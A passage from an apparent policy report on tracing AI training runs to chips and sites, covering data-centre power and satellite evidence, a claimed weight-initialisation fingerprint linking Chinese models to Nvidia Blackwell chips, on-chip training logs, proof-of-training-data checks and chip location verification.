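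At Colossus, the run could not be distinguished from ordinary variation in power use. Epoch AI's estimates of the site's total power ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, a range dozens of times larger than the run's own power use. A run is even harder to detect at a site with many tenants, because the utility's meter records their combined electricity use and one customer's training run may begin as another's ends.

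A small site that one developer used for a single run would be much easier to interpret. The utility would see the load rise to about 5 MW, stay there for three months and then drop, for a total of about 11 GWh. But analysts are least likely to find small sites. Epoch AI acknowledges that it misses many data centres below 100 MW, and the Federation of American Scientists limits its advice mainly to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, since smaller ones may occupy existing buildings. An investigator would probably need another lead, such as a delivery address or a tender, to find a small site. She could then ask whether the site had the power at all, as US officials did with OBON's missing data-centre capacity.

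Satellite images and electricity records do not identify a data centre's tenant. An image taken after xAI rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic would show the same roof and cooling towers as one taken before, and the utility would presumably still bill whichever company runs the site. Epoch AI notes that developers' arrangements with hyperscalers for a particular data centre are often secret, so even with a perfect analysis of a building it sometimes does not know who uses it or how much of it they use. Its unit of analysis is also larger than a training cluster, because it treats buildings up to about 10 km apart as one data centre if they share a hardware owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them.

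Satellite images that date a site's construction can rule out a training run there before the site existed. They can't show in which later months a run took place, because a building may operate for decades and a 90-day run leaves no mark on the outside.

### Linking models to sites through ownership

When a data centre's tenant is unknown, one option is to assume that companies train in their own data centres. Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian (2026) made this assumption in *Certificates without Electrons* to measure how AI affects the American power grid. For each major model release, they used a commercial database of 3,862 data centres to identify every AI data centre that the developer operated or had under contract. They then compared the areas around those sites with similar areas elsewhere, before and after the release.

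They found that fossil-fuel generators within 20 miles produced more electricity before the release, which they attribute to training, and after it, which they attribute to people using the model. They also estimated that customers near the data centres had 0.5 to 1 more outages a year. When they assigned the release dates or the locations at random, the effects disappeared. This suggests that the grid near these companies' data centres does change around the time of a release, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular model caused the change.

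Golden and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on which models run at which sites. A company may train a model at a third party's cloud facilities that are missing from their inventory, and it may serve users from different sites than those where it trained the model. Their figures are averages over all of a company's AI data centres, so they understate the effect at the training site if training was concentrated there, and may overstate it if the company trained somewhere else.

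The study links Anthropic to Google, for example, because of their cloud partnership, so any model Anthropic trained on the chips it rents from Amazon would be counted against Google's buildings instead of Amazon's.

The study's search window may also miss the main training run. Companies rarely publish training dates, so the study mostly uses release dates and looks for training in the two months before. OpenAI has said it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before its release. For a model with that schedule, the extra generation in the two months before release could not come from the main training run, though it might come from testing or other work at the site.

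The design works better for estimating an average effect than for attribution. For an average, an economist can tolerate some wrong matches and can repeat the analysis with stricter samples, as Golden and colleagues did, but an investigator needs the specific match to be right. The study lists confirmed training locations for only a handful of models, including GPT-4 in West Des Moines, Iowa, and Google's PaLM in Mayes County, Oklahoma. Those locations came from company statements and a local news report, not from the grid data.

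### Tracking chips or searching for buildings

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-safety research organisation, argue that governments checking an international agreement on AI should concentrate on chips. In an appendix to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they say a forbidden training run would be hard to detect, because a state might divide it among sites with 5,000 H100s each. Such a site draws about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and around 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 MW. The work chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so the same computing power would need only about 2.3 MW two years later. Cooling equipment for AI chips may look distinctive, but Scher and Thiergart expect a state could hide it.

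They also think buildings are the wrong target. When they wrote, more than 80 per cent of the power used by data centres went to work other than AI, so inspectors would visit many sites with no AI chips, including some that run secret government networks. Inspectors would have to count chips once inside anyway, and the chips come from fewer than 20 factories, which are far easier to watch than every warehouse with a power line.

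This argument is strong against a state determined to hide, and the 5 MW example supports it. Images are more useful when the developer is an ordinary company with no reason to disguise its building, which is probably the more common situation in attribution. Smuggled chips missing from a register still need power and cooling. Anyone can buy images of a site abroad, including old ones, without asking its government, whereas an investigator can't collect location data afterwards if no one recorded it at the time.

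The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that images can't show the chips, but considers them good enough to verify construction and roughly estimate capacity. Scher and Thiergart themselves recommend monitoring both chips and data-centre construction, and say that monitoring data centres alone may be enough where no one is trying very hard to hide.

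## Hardware traces in a model's published weights

Cooling equipment and electricity data can show that a site could have hosted a training run, but the calculation depends on which chips the run used. The simplest way to identify them is to read what the developer published about the model.

### What developers disclose

Some developers disclose which chips they trained on. Tencent wrote in the README file published with Hunyuan-Large's weights that it had trained the model on Nvidia's H20 (Gupta, 2024), a slower chip that complied with US export rules. DeepSeek reported that it trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s.

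Many other developers publish nothing about their training hardware. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* covers the 4,000 most-downloaded models, as of early May 2026, on the company's site, the main one for open-weight models. Hugging Face searched each model's description page, its GitHub page and any attached paper for words that point to a chip maker, such as "Trainium" for Amazon or "CUDA", Nvidia's programming platform. It concluded that developers disclose their training hardware only sparsely. Some of the matches may mislead, since a page can mention CUDA just to explain how to run the finished model.

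Hugging Face found that Zhipu AI was the only notable laboratory to name Huawei's Ascend chips in its training documents. Many press reports also link DeepSeek to Ascend, but DeepSeek has not confirmed this in its model pages or technical reports. A developer that trained on chips it was not supposed to have would be the least likely to disclose it, so an investigator needs a way to identify the chips that does not rely on the developer's word.

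### How starting values depend on the chip

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published such a method on 12 November 2026 through Unemployment Labs, the non-profit research group he leads. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* presents evidence that six recent models from four Chinese companies began on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to China. All of the evidence comes from the models' published weights.

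Before training begins, software fills the model with random-looking numbers, a step called initialisation. A formula generates them from a single number, called the seed. The same seed and settings always give the same sequence, so engineers can repeat an experiment exactly.

A large model needs billions of starting values, so PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building AI models, produces them on the GPU in many parallel threads. The number of threads depends on how many processing units the GPU has. Each thread generates its own sequence of numbers, and the threads take turns filling positions. The first thread fills position 1, the second fills position 2, and after the last thread has placed a number, the first thread fills the next position.

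Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, relays a simplified example from DePue. The first worker's numbers land in positions 1, 49 and 97 if there are 48 workers, and in positions 1, 41 and 81 if there are 40. The table extends the example to show what each position holds.

| Position | With 48 workers | With 40 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worker 1, first number | Worker 1, first number |
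| 40 | Worker 40, first number | Worker 40, first number |
| 41 | Worker 41, first number | Worker 1, second number |
| 49 | Worker 1, second number | Worker 9, second number |
| 97 | Worker 1, third number | Worker 17, third number |

The first 40 positions hold the same numbers in both cases, and every later position holds a different one.

The number of threads a GPU uses to generate a model's starting weights depends on the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* lists 132 processing units for Nvidia's Hopper chips, 148 for the Blackwell B series and 152 for the GB series, with 2,048 threads per unit when the set of weights is large. A Hopper chip therefore uses 270,336 threads, a Blackwell B chip 303,104 and a GB chip 311,296. DeepSeek-V3's main vocabulary table alone has about 927 million weights, so nearly all of its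 starting values would be in different places if a Blackwell rather than a Hopper had generated them.

Training then changes most of the weights, but not all. A language model has a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and developers usually reserve some spare tokens that never occur in the training data. The rows for those tokens can keep their starting values exactly. Other weights change but still slightly resemble their starting values, and this resemblance is measurable across millions of weights.

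### Searching for the seed and the layout

DePue didn't know the seed or the layout for any of the models, so he had to search for both together. He tried about six trillion combinations, enough to cover every 32-bit seed (about 4.3 billion) with some 1,400 layouts each. He compared the values each combination would produce with the published weights, then tested the best settings on weights he had kept out of the search.

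With so many attempts, some unrelated numbers will match by chance. DePue expects the strongest accidental match to reach about 8 sigma, where sigma measures how far a result is above random variation. His estimate is slightly cautious, since the usual formula for the largest of six trillion random draws gives a little over 7. The best result for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test he reports reached 20.

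Training can erase most of a starting pattern and still leave a strong statistical match. The correlation between two unrelated lists of n numbers is typically about 1/√n, or 0.001 for a million weights. If a million trained weights kept a correlation of 0.05 with their starting values, the match would be 50 standard deviations above chance.

DePue also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, and the result agreed with the developer every time. One was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, whose weights match a chip with 152 units. Nvidia's technical report names the GB200 for one phase of that model's training. A method that was wrong more than 12 per cent of the time would have less than a 5 per cent chance of getting 24 right in a row. Most of the 24 models probably ran on Hopper chips, the standard generation until recently, so the result is weaker evidence that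 the method works for Blackwell.

### Tests on physical chips

The best evidence comes from DePue's tests on real GPUs with unmodified PyTorch. He selected 469 rows from DeepSeek-V4-Flash that seemed to have kept their starting values. A Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 of them bit for bit, and an H100 reproduced none. According to the Russian site iXBT's *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell*, another 16 rows correlated highly with the B300's output, and training had partly changed the remaining eight.

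For the older DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving starting values, equal to eight full rows, and the B300 did not. DePue recovered the same seed for both models, and the values no longer matched when he changed the seed by one. For Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, he rented a GB200, which reproduced all 13 preserved rows he tested.

A chip can't reproduce thousands of numbers exactly by luck, so we can rule out chance in the DeepSeek matches without relying on DePue's estimate of the odds. But he confirmed only two of the six models on physical Blackwell chips.

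| Developer | Earlier model that matches Hopper | Newer model that matches Blackwell | Processing units | Test on a physical Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026) | 148 (B200 or B300) | 445 of 469 rows exact |
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Pro (April 2026) | 152 (GB200 or GB300) | None |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 152 | All 13 rows |
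| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3.1-Pro (November 2026) | 152 | None |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) | 148 | None |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | 152 | None |

The six models probably come from five training runs, because Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3, and DePue thinks it may be K3 with more fine-tuning.

The newest models DePue could read from five other Chinese companies, Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun, match Hopper rather than Blackwell. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", large clusters of chips designed specifically for AI, and DePue found no Nvidia trace in that model. The missing trace is consistent with Meituan's account but doesn't confirm it, because a model that started on Nvidia hardware may also have no readable trace.

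U.S. officials and press reports had already alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot used Blackwell chips, but had not published technical evidence. The companies had not commented on DePue's findings in the coverage reviewed for The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*.

### What a match leaves open

#### Initialisation and training can use different chips

The trace dates from when the developer generated the model's starting weights. A developer could generate these on one rented machine within minutes, save them, and then train the model for three months on different hardware. DePue says his evidence supports, but doesn't prove, the conclusion that Blackwell chips also did the training.

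Most developers probably use the same chips to create a model's starting values and to train it. In all 24 test cases, the traces that the starting values left in the weights matched the training hardware the developer disclosed. If developers often used different chips for the two steps, some of the 24 should have disagreed. A Chinese company with a few Blackwells and many older chips would have more reason than most to use different chips.

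Zhipu's models show why an investigator should distinguish the chips used to initialise a model from those used to train it. Hugging Face found references to Huawei's Ascend chips in Zhipu's training documents, while DePue found a trace of Nvidia's Hopper chips in Zhipu's newest readable model. The two findings may concern different models, or Zhipu may have initialised a model on Nvidia chips and trained it on Huawei's.

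#### Later models inherit the trace

Fine-tuning starts from finished weights, so the new model keeps the old model's hardware trace. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, released six weeks before K3, consists mostly of Hopper-period weights, but a small part, which Moonshot presumably added later, matches the B200 or B300. An investigator who checked only the main weights would have missed the newer chips.

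Surviving starting values can also help with attribution. If the start-up in the earlier example published its fine-tuned chatbot without naming the base model, these values would still match the laboratory's original, but they would contain no information about the few dozen chips that the start-up rented.

#### A chip type is not a place, an owner or a customer

DePue states that his findings don't show where the chips were, how the companies got access to them or whether anyone broke export rules. A developer could have produced the same trace on smuggled chips in Inner Mongolia or on rented ones in Malaysia.

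An investigator who knows the type of chip still knows which machines to look for. The B200 and B300 usually come in servers of eight, and the GB200 and GB300 in racks of 72. Unemployment Labs estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 chips, which would fill 28 to 35 racks. At about 120 kW a rack, they would draw around 4 MW and need liquid cooling. Server makers and compute providers could search their records for customers with that many racks. The Gigabyte rack in the Shanghai loan papers had the right number of chips for one rack, but this run would have needed far more than one.

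DeepSeek's two V4 models started on different kinds of Blackwell machine. If each model trained where it started, an investigator should expect two clusters, perhaps at different sites or from different providers.

#### Hopper chips look alike

The H800, the H200 and the main version of the H100 all have 132 processing units, so they leave identical traces and DePue's method cannot tell them apart. This matters because the chips have different legal histories in China. DeepSeek and Moonshot say their Hopper-era models ran on H800s, which Chinese companies could once buy legally, unlike H100s. H200 sales to China are now legal, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. DePue's method therefore can't support or refute a claim that a company had only H800s.

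Blackwell matches have the same problem on a smaller scale, because the method can't tell a B200 from a B300 or a GB200 from a GB300. It also can't tell one B300 from another, which requires measurements on the chips themselves.

#### AMD chips can produce the same layout

AMD's MI300X normally has 304 compute units. DePue tested one with only 148 or 152 of them active and got the same layouts as on a Blackwell.

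For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, he could rule out AMD because Nvidia and AMD chips occasionally round a number differently. They did so for 377 of the preserved values he examined, of which 363 matched Nvidia's answer, none matched AMD's, and 14 matched neither. He had no such evidence for the other five models, including Kimi K3, even though a real GB200 reproduced Kimi K3's preserved rows.

DePue considers AMD very unlikely for those five, because the developer would have had to use the same unusual configuration throughout the cluster. That argument seems strongest for MiniMax-M3, which matches 148 units. The other four match 152 units, half the number in an MI300X, so a developer could get that layout by splitting each chip in two. If the developer did use MI300Xs, the investigator should look for AMD's chips, but the export question would be the same, since the MI300X also needs a US licence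 for China.

#### Many models have no trace to read

The method requires the weights, so an investigator can't use it on a model that a company only sells access to, unless a court orders the company to hand over the file. Even with the weights, she learns nothing about the GPU if the developer generated the starting values on a CPU, because PyTorch then uses a different generator, which produces numbers in an order that doesn't depend on the GPU. Google's JAX framework is designed to generate the same numbers on any type of chip, so its users wouldn't leave this kind of trace either.

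A developer can also fake a trace. Any computer can calculate the values that a given seed and layout would produce, so a company with Blackwells could initialize its next model with the values an H100 layout would produce. A US official predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of American chips before releasing its new model, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. If DeepSeek tried to do so with V4-Flash, it failed to remove the signs in the spare rows.

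DePue found no readable trace in the later DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek may have removed it, initialised the model differently or trained it in a way that overwrote the starting values. Developers had little reason to disguise their starting values before DePue published his method, so traces in models released before then are more reliable than traces in later ones.

### How many chips the runs would have taken

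Unemployment Labs estimated chip counts with the formula from the earlier example, again assuming 35 per cent utilisation. It assumed runs of two to three months, or six to eight weeks for V4-Flash. For DeepSeek-V3, the formula gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed.

Some press figures are above the upper end of Unemployment Labs' best estimates. Fakti.bg's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets* and iXBT both report 4,500 chips for Kimi K3 and about 12,000 for the five runs together.

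| Model | Unemployment Labs, best estimate | Unemployment Labs, range | Fakti.bg and iXBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 | Not given |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 | 3,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 | 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 | Not given |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 | Not given |
| All five | 6,600–9,250 (sum) | Not given | About 12,000 |

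Unemployment Labs also gives a lower cost for the largest clusters, $150 million to $200 million each, compared with $200 million to $300 million in Financial Express and iXBT. Both estimates assume about $70,000 a chip, so the difference comes from the chip counts. The most likely explanation is that the press used another version of the report, which The Vanguard says Unemployment Labs revised on 12 November.

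Both sets of figures are estimates. The Vanguard expresses little confidence in its chip counts, which depend on assumptions that the weights can't confirm. The counts also assume that the model was trained on Blackwells. A developer that started the model on a Blackwell but trained it on H100s would have needed at least twice as many chips. The cost figures apply only if the developer bought its chips. Unemployment Labs took its price from a report about Blackwells being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, another Chinese company, and a developer that rented chips there for three months would pay a fraction of that price.

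The low end of a range can rule out a suspect with too few chips, but the range for Kimi K3 is too wide to identify one customer among several that rented thousands of chips.

### Who has checked the findings

Outside checks were incomplete in mid-November. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report, DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently checked his results, but he has not named them. Both companies compete with the Chinese developers, so a named check by a university or a standards body would carry more weight.

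Soha also cites a 14 November analysis by the outlet New Runtime, which found that DePue's public code repository had data for only five sets of weights. It lacked data for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro, so outsiders could use it to check at most four of the six models DePue flagged. No outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical GPUs. Kasanmascheff reports that DePue offers reviewers his scripts, selected rows and test outputs on request.

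The DeepSeek-V4-Flash test should be fairly easy to repeat. Anyone can download the model, and the test needs PyTorch, the seed, the list of rows and an hour or so on a rented B300. A failed replication would seriously weaken DePue's claim. The statistical matches for the other models are harder to check, because a reviewer must also judge how DePue chose his layouts and corrected for the number of attempts.

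### Matching a model to a training run

A model's starting weights may also help with the hardest step in tracing, which is linking a published model to the particular run that produced it. *SeedPrints* (2025) tests whether a model keeps a recognisable bias from these weights. Because they are random, they make the model favour some tokens over others even before training, and the seed determines which ones.

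*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) explains part of the cause. In an untrained model, the internal representations of different tokens bunch together along one random direction, which the seed determines. The model can therefore give some tokens probabilities orders of magnitude higher than others, whatever the input.

The bias that *SeedPrints* measures is weak but remains statistically detectable throughout training. In tests on models similar to Llama and Qwen, the method could distinguish models that started from different seeds, and it still worked after changes to the training data or the weights. The bias reveals nothing about the chips, but it could help an investigator who had something to compare with the published model, such as an early copy of the weights from a suspect's cloud storage. If the two shared the same bias, they probably came from the same starting point, even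 if the suspect had since fine-tuned and renamed the model.

A seed recovered with DePue's method could serve a similar purpose. Developers usually record the seed in a run's configuration file, which may also list the number and type of chips. An investigator with a court order for that file could check whether the seeds match. A match would be good evidence only if the seed were unusual, because many engineers keep their software's default or reuse an old favourite. DeepSeek-V3 and V4-Flash have the same seed even though their training started on different generations of chip.

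### What a model's answers reveal about hardware

When a company doesn't publish its weights, an investigator can study only the model's answers. In 2024 Cheng Zhang, Hanna Foerster and colleagues showed that small differences in how GPUs round numbers can identify the type of GPU that is running a model. With full access to the model, their classifier distinguished between GPUs with 84 to 100 per cent accuracy. With access only to the model's inputs and outputs, it was up to three times better than random guessing.

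This test is for customers who want to know whether a provider is using the hardware it advertises. It identifies the chips now running the model, which may differ from the chips that trained it and may belong to another company. A Chinese company could train a model on Blackwells in Malaysia and run it on Huawei chips in China, or the reverse. The test could therefore support a claim that a company has access to a restricted chip, but it would not link that chip to the training run.

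## Logs and location checks built into chips

If chips kept records of their work, an investigator could use them to find the chips that trained a model, even when its weights contain no readable trace of the hardware. No one collects such records at scale yet. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to create them so that governments can check that nobody is secretly training models in breach of agreed limits. The same logs could help trace a model after its release.

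### Snapshots of the weights in a chip's memory

During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in memory, and those weights change at every step. Under Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (built-in software that the chip's maker controls) pauses the chip at random moments, copies the weights to the owner's storage and calculates a hash of the copy. A hash is a short number that changes completely if any bit of the data changes, so it can identify the weights without revealing them. The firmware either keeps the hash where the owner can't edit it or signs it and sends it to a server the inspectors trust. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each pause.

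Inspectors would choose chips at random from a register of owners. They would check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering. For every hash, the developer would have to produce the matching weights and a training history that leads to them. Shavit would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

A hash of model weights logged by a chip could link a published model to its training run, which ordinary records rarely do. If the hash matched a point in the model's training history, the investigator would have found one of the chips that trained it and could ask the chip's owner who was using it at the time. The hash is of little use without the training history, because nobody can turn it back into weights, and weights from the middle of a run differ from the finished ones.

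AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit found no straightforward way for firmware to recognise training. Until someone finds one, owners would have to leave the logging off on some chips, and a developer could train on those.

### How many chips inspectors would have to sample

The number depends on what share of the owner's chips took part in the run, and on how likely each of them is to have saved a snapshot recently:

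chance of catching the run = 1 − (1 − share of chips used × chance of a recent snapshot)^(chips inspected)

Shavit considers an owner with 100,000 H100s and a training run of about 1e25 FLOP. At peak speed, 314 of those chips, or 0.314 per cent, could finish the run in a year. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95 per cent chance of having saved at least one in the past 30 days. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 0.298 per cent chance of holding evidence of the run. Inspecting 771 chips over the year, or about 63 a month, gives a 90 per cent chance of finding such evidence.

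Finishing sooner hardly helps a cheat, because a shorter run needs more chips and each month's sample is more likely to include one of them. The inspection estimate is also conservative, because chips run well below peak speed in real training. At 35 per cent utilisation, the run needs almost three times as many chips, and about 270 inspections a year would be enough.

Smaller runs take far more inspections to catch. For a run the size of GPT-3's, about 3e23 FLOP, inspectors would have to check 24,300 of the 100,000 chips every year, compared with 60 for a run of 1.3e26 FLOP. Shavit also estimated that catching a 1e25 FLOP run anywhere in the world would take about 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors checking 1,000 chips each, assuming there are 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites,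 had 280 inspectors in 2021.

The guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the legal limit, because a snapshot from the first part of an illegal run looks the same as one from a legal run. An investigator tracing a known model doesn't have this problem, since she can use any snapshot from the run. She needs hashes that are months or years old, but at 32 bytes per hash, a chip would collect little more than a kilobyte a year.

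### Checking a developer's training history

The logs would be worthless if a developer could invent a false history that ended in the right weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) tests ways to detect such false histories. It defines a "proof of training data" as a procedure that lets a developer convince a checker which data produced a model. The checker receives the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and the checkpoints (copies of the weights that developers already save at intervals during large runs).

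Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the checker repeats only parts of it. The checker starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data that supposedly came next, and compares the result with the following checkpoint. The two won't match exactly, because hardware introduces small random differences, but the gap should be small compared with how far the weights moved between the checkpoints.

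A test that takes less compute covers the rest of the run. A model fits data it has just trained on better than data it has never seen, and this effect is usually strongest at the next checkpoint. The checker can run 1 per cent of the data through the checkpoints and see whether the effect peaks where it should, given the training history. Choi and colleagues estimate that these tests take about 1.3 per cent of the original training compute, not counting any retraining.

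The developer must also calculate the run's random seed from a hash of the training data. The seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing a single bit of the data changes both. Without this rule, a dishonest developer could start a fake run close to the finished weights, or arrange the data to push the weights towards them. A seed made this way would also be practically unique to its run, unlike the seed DeepSeek used for both V3 and V4-Flash.

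A dishonest developer would have to fake checkpoints, data and memorisation that all agree with one another. Choi and colleagues simulated four attempts:

| Cheat | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| Joining the start of one run to the end of another | The weights jump, and later checkpoints show no memory of the earlier data |
| Hiding the jump with invented checkpoints in between | The invented checkpoints haven't memorised the data they supposedly trained on |
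| Training on extra data in secret | The weights move too far in the affected segments, and retraining gives a different result |
| Claiming data that the developer never used | Too many of the claimed examples look new to the model |

The third cheat can still work if the developer adds a modest amount of data in only a few segments. Checkers can make any cheat riskier by keeping some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, because the developer must then commit to its training history without knowing how they will examine it.

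The evidence comes from small models. The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and 8.8 billion tokens, which took about 6.5e18 FLOP by the usual formula. The 1e25 FLOP run in the earlier example used 1.5 million times as much compute. The memorisation effect grew stronger in larger models, which is encouraging, but it weakened near the end of training. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because the data doesn't exist before training starts. Developers of reasoning models now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so a checker could verify only part of such a model's training.

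### Proving that a firm did not train a model

Verified records of what its chips did would let a company show that it had too little spare capacity for an undeclared run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this compute accounting. The owner keeps a register of its chips' work, and outsiders test the register, for example by re-running some of the declared work. The owner then adds up the verified chip-hours to show that too few remain for the run in question. A 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, published by the research organisation RAND, addresses the same problem.

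Suppose a company had 4,000 H100s during the 90 days when someone trained the example model. That is 8.64 million chip-hours, more than the 7.9 million the model needed, so capacity alone doesn't rule the company out. If checkers verify that 7.5 million of those hours went to its own models and customers' work, 1.14 million are unaccounted for. Those hours could supply about 1.4e24 FLOP at 35 per cent utilisation, or 2.1e24 at 50 per cent.

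That clears the company if the investigator's estimate of the run's size is accurate to within a factor of three. If the estimate is accurate only to within a factor of ten, the company would have to account for about 94 per cent of its hours.

A guilty company would try to overstate its computing time in the register, perhaps by claiming that a declared model took 5 million hours when it took 3 million. Re-running a few segments of the training run would show roughly how long they should take, and the test for unused data would catch a company that exaggerated how much data it trained on.

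Innocent firms would probably benefit most. A verified account could clear the 15 or so firms wrongly flagged in the earlier search for an unknown developer, even if nobody found the real one. But it would cover only the chips the checkers knew about, so a firm would also have to show that neither it nor its subsidiaries had others.

Extra hardware could reduce how much a checker must take on trust. In one design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a secure processor sits beside the AI chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots or compare the chip's memory with the declared work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

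A simpler measure is to limit the bandwidth between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that the groups can send out answers but not exchange training updates. A company that only serves finished models could then show that its chips can't be used in a large training run, without revealing its code.

### Timing a chip's reply

A location check shows where a chip is but, unlike a training log, not what it is doing. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes one popular method. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity, and the server times the reply.

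Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 km away. If the owner says a chip is in Singapore but has moved it to Shanghai, roughly 3,800 km away, its replies to a Singapore server will take at least 38 milliseconds over fibre. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its replies, but not nearer.

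Response timing proves only that a device with the chip's identity is nearby. The chip proves its identity with a secret key stored in its hardware, and anyone who extracts the key can leave a decoy to answer location checks while the real chip is elsewhere. Nvidia did not design the security features that hold these keys to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access, and laboratory tools such as focused ion beams might be able to extract the keys.

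Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, suggest identifying each GPU by tiny differences left by manufacturing. Their program makes threads on different parts of the chip race to add one to a shared counter, and records the order in which they get there, which varies from chip to chip. A server sends a number that changes which threads race and how long each waits, so an owner can't simply replay an old answer. Before selling a chip, the maker would record its answers to many such numbers.

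Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented H200s, with two challenge numbers and ten runs each. They identified the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time from one run, and every time from the better match of two runs (95 per cent confidence interval 98.5 to 100 per cent). Distinguishing millions of chips would be far harder, and they say they would need more fingerprints per chip at larger scale. They have not yet shown that a fingerprint survives transport, restarts and changes in temperature.

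A bigger problem may be that owners could speed up the program. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who made it 1 per cent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of about 2,900 km. Tee and Happel acknowledge that the method is secure only if owners can't speed up the program or simulate the chip. Until that is shown, the fingerprint is better suited to confirming which chip an inspector is looking at than to measuring how far away it is.

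### Nvidia's tracking tool

In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that customers install to monitor their GPUs. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, it estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to support Blackwell chips first and was looking at ways to include older ones.

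Nvidia first required the tool in Southeast Asia, for computing providers that want to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cites Bloomberg. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require the tool for all neocloud providers outside the United States. It said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is less than 4 per cent of the number of Hopper chips it sold in 2024 alone.

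Accounts differ on who sees the data from Nvidia's GPU monitoring software. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, writes that the software sends the data to a dashboard on Nvidia's cloud platform. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* cites a TechCrunch report that Nvidia does not receive data directly and that the software cannot identify smuggled chips by itself. Both accounts could be right if Nvidia hosts the dashboard but the customer controls the data.

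A smuggler won't install the location-reporting tool, but where it is compulsory, chips that never report could stand out. If a provider bought 5,000 GPUs and only 3,000 ever reported a location, Nvidia or BIS would have a reason to ask about the rest.

The tool's other readings may be more useful for attribution than the location. Jacobs lists power use, GPU use, memory traffic and the performance of links between machines. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier and similar methods use much the same signals to recognise training. So if operators had to keep these readings for five years, as they must keep export paperwork, they would have a dated record of large runs.

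### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would make location checks a legal requirement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the bill would require chipmakers to track advanced chips and tell the government if they suspect that some have reached prohibited users.

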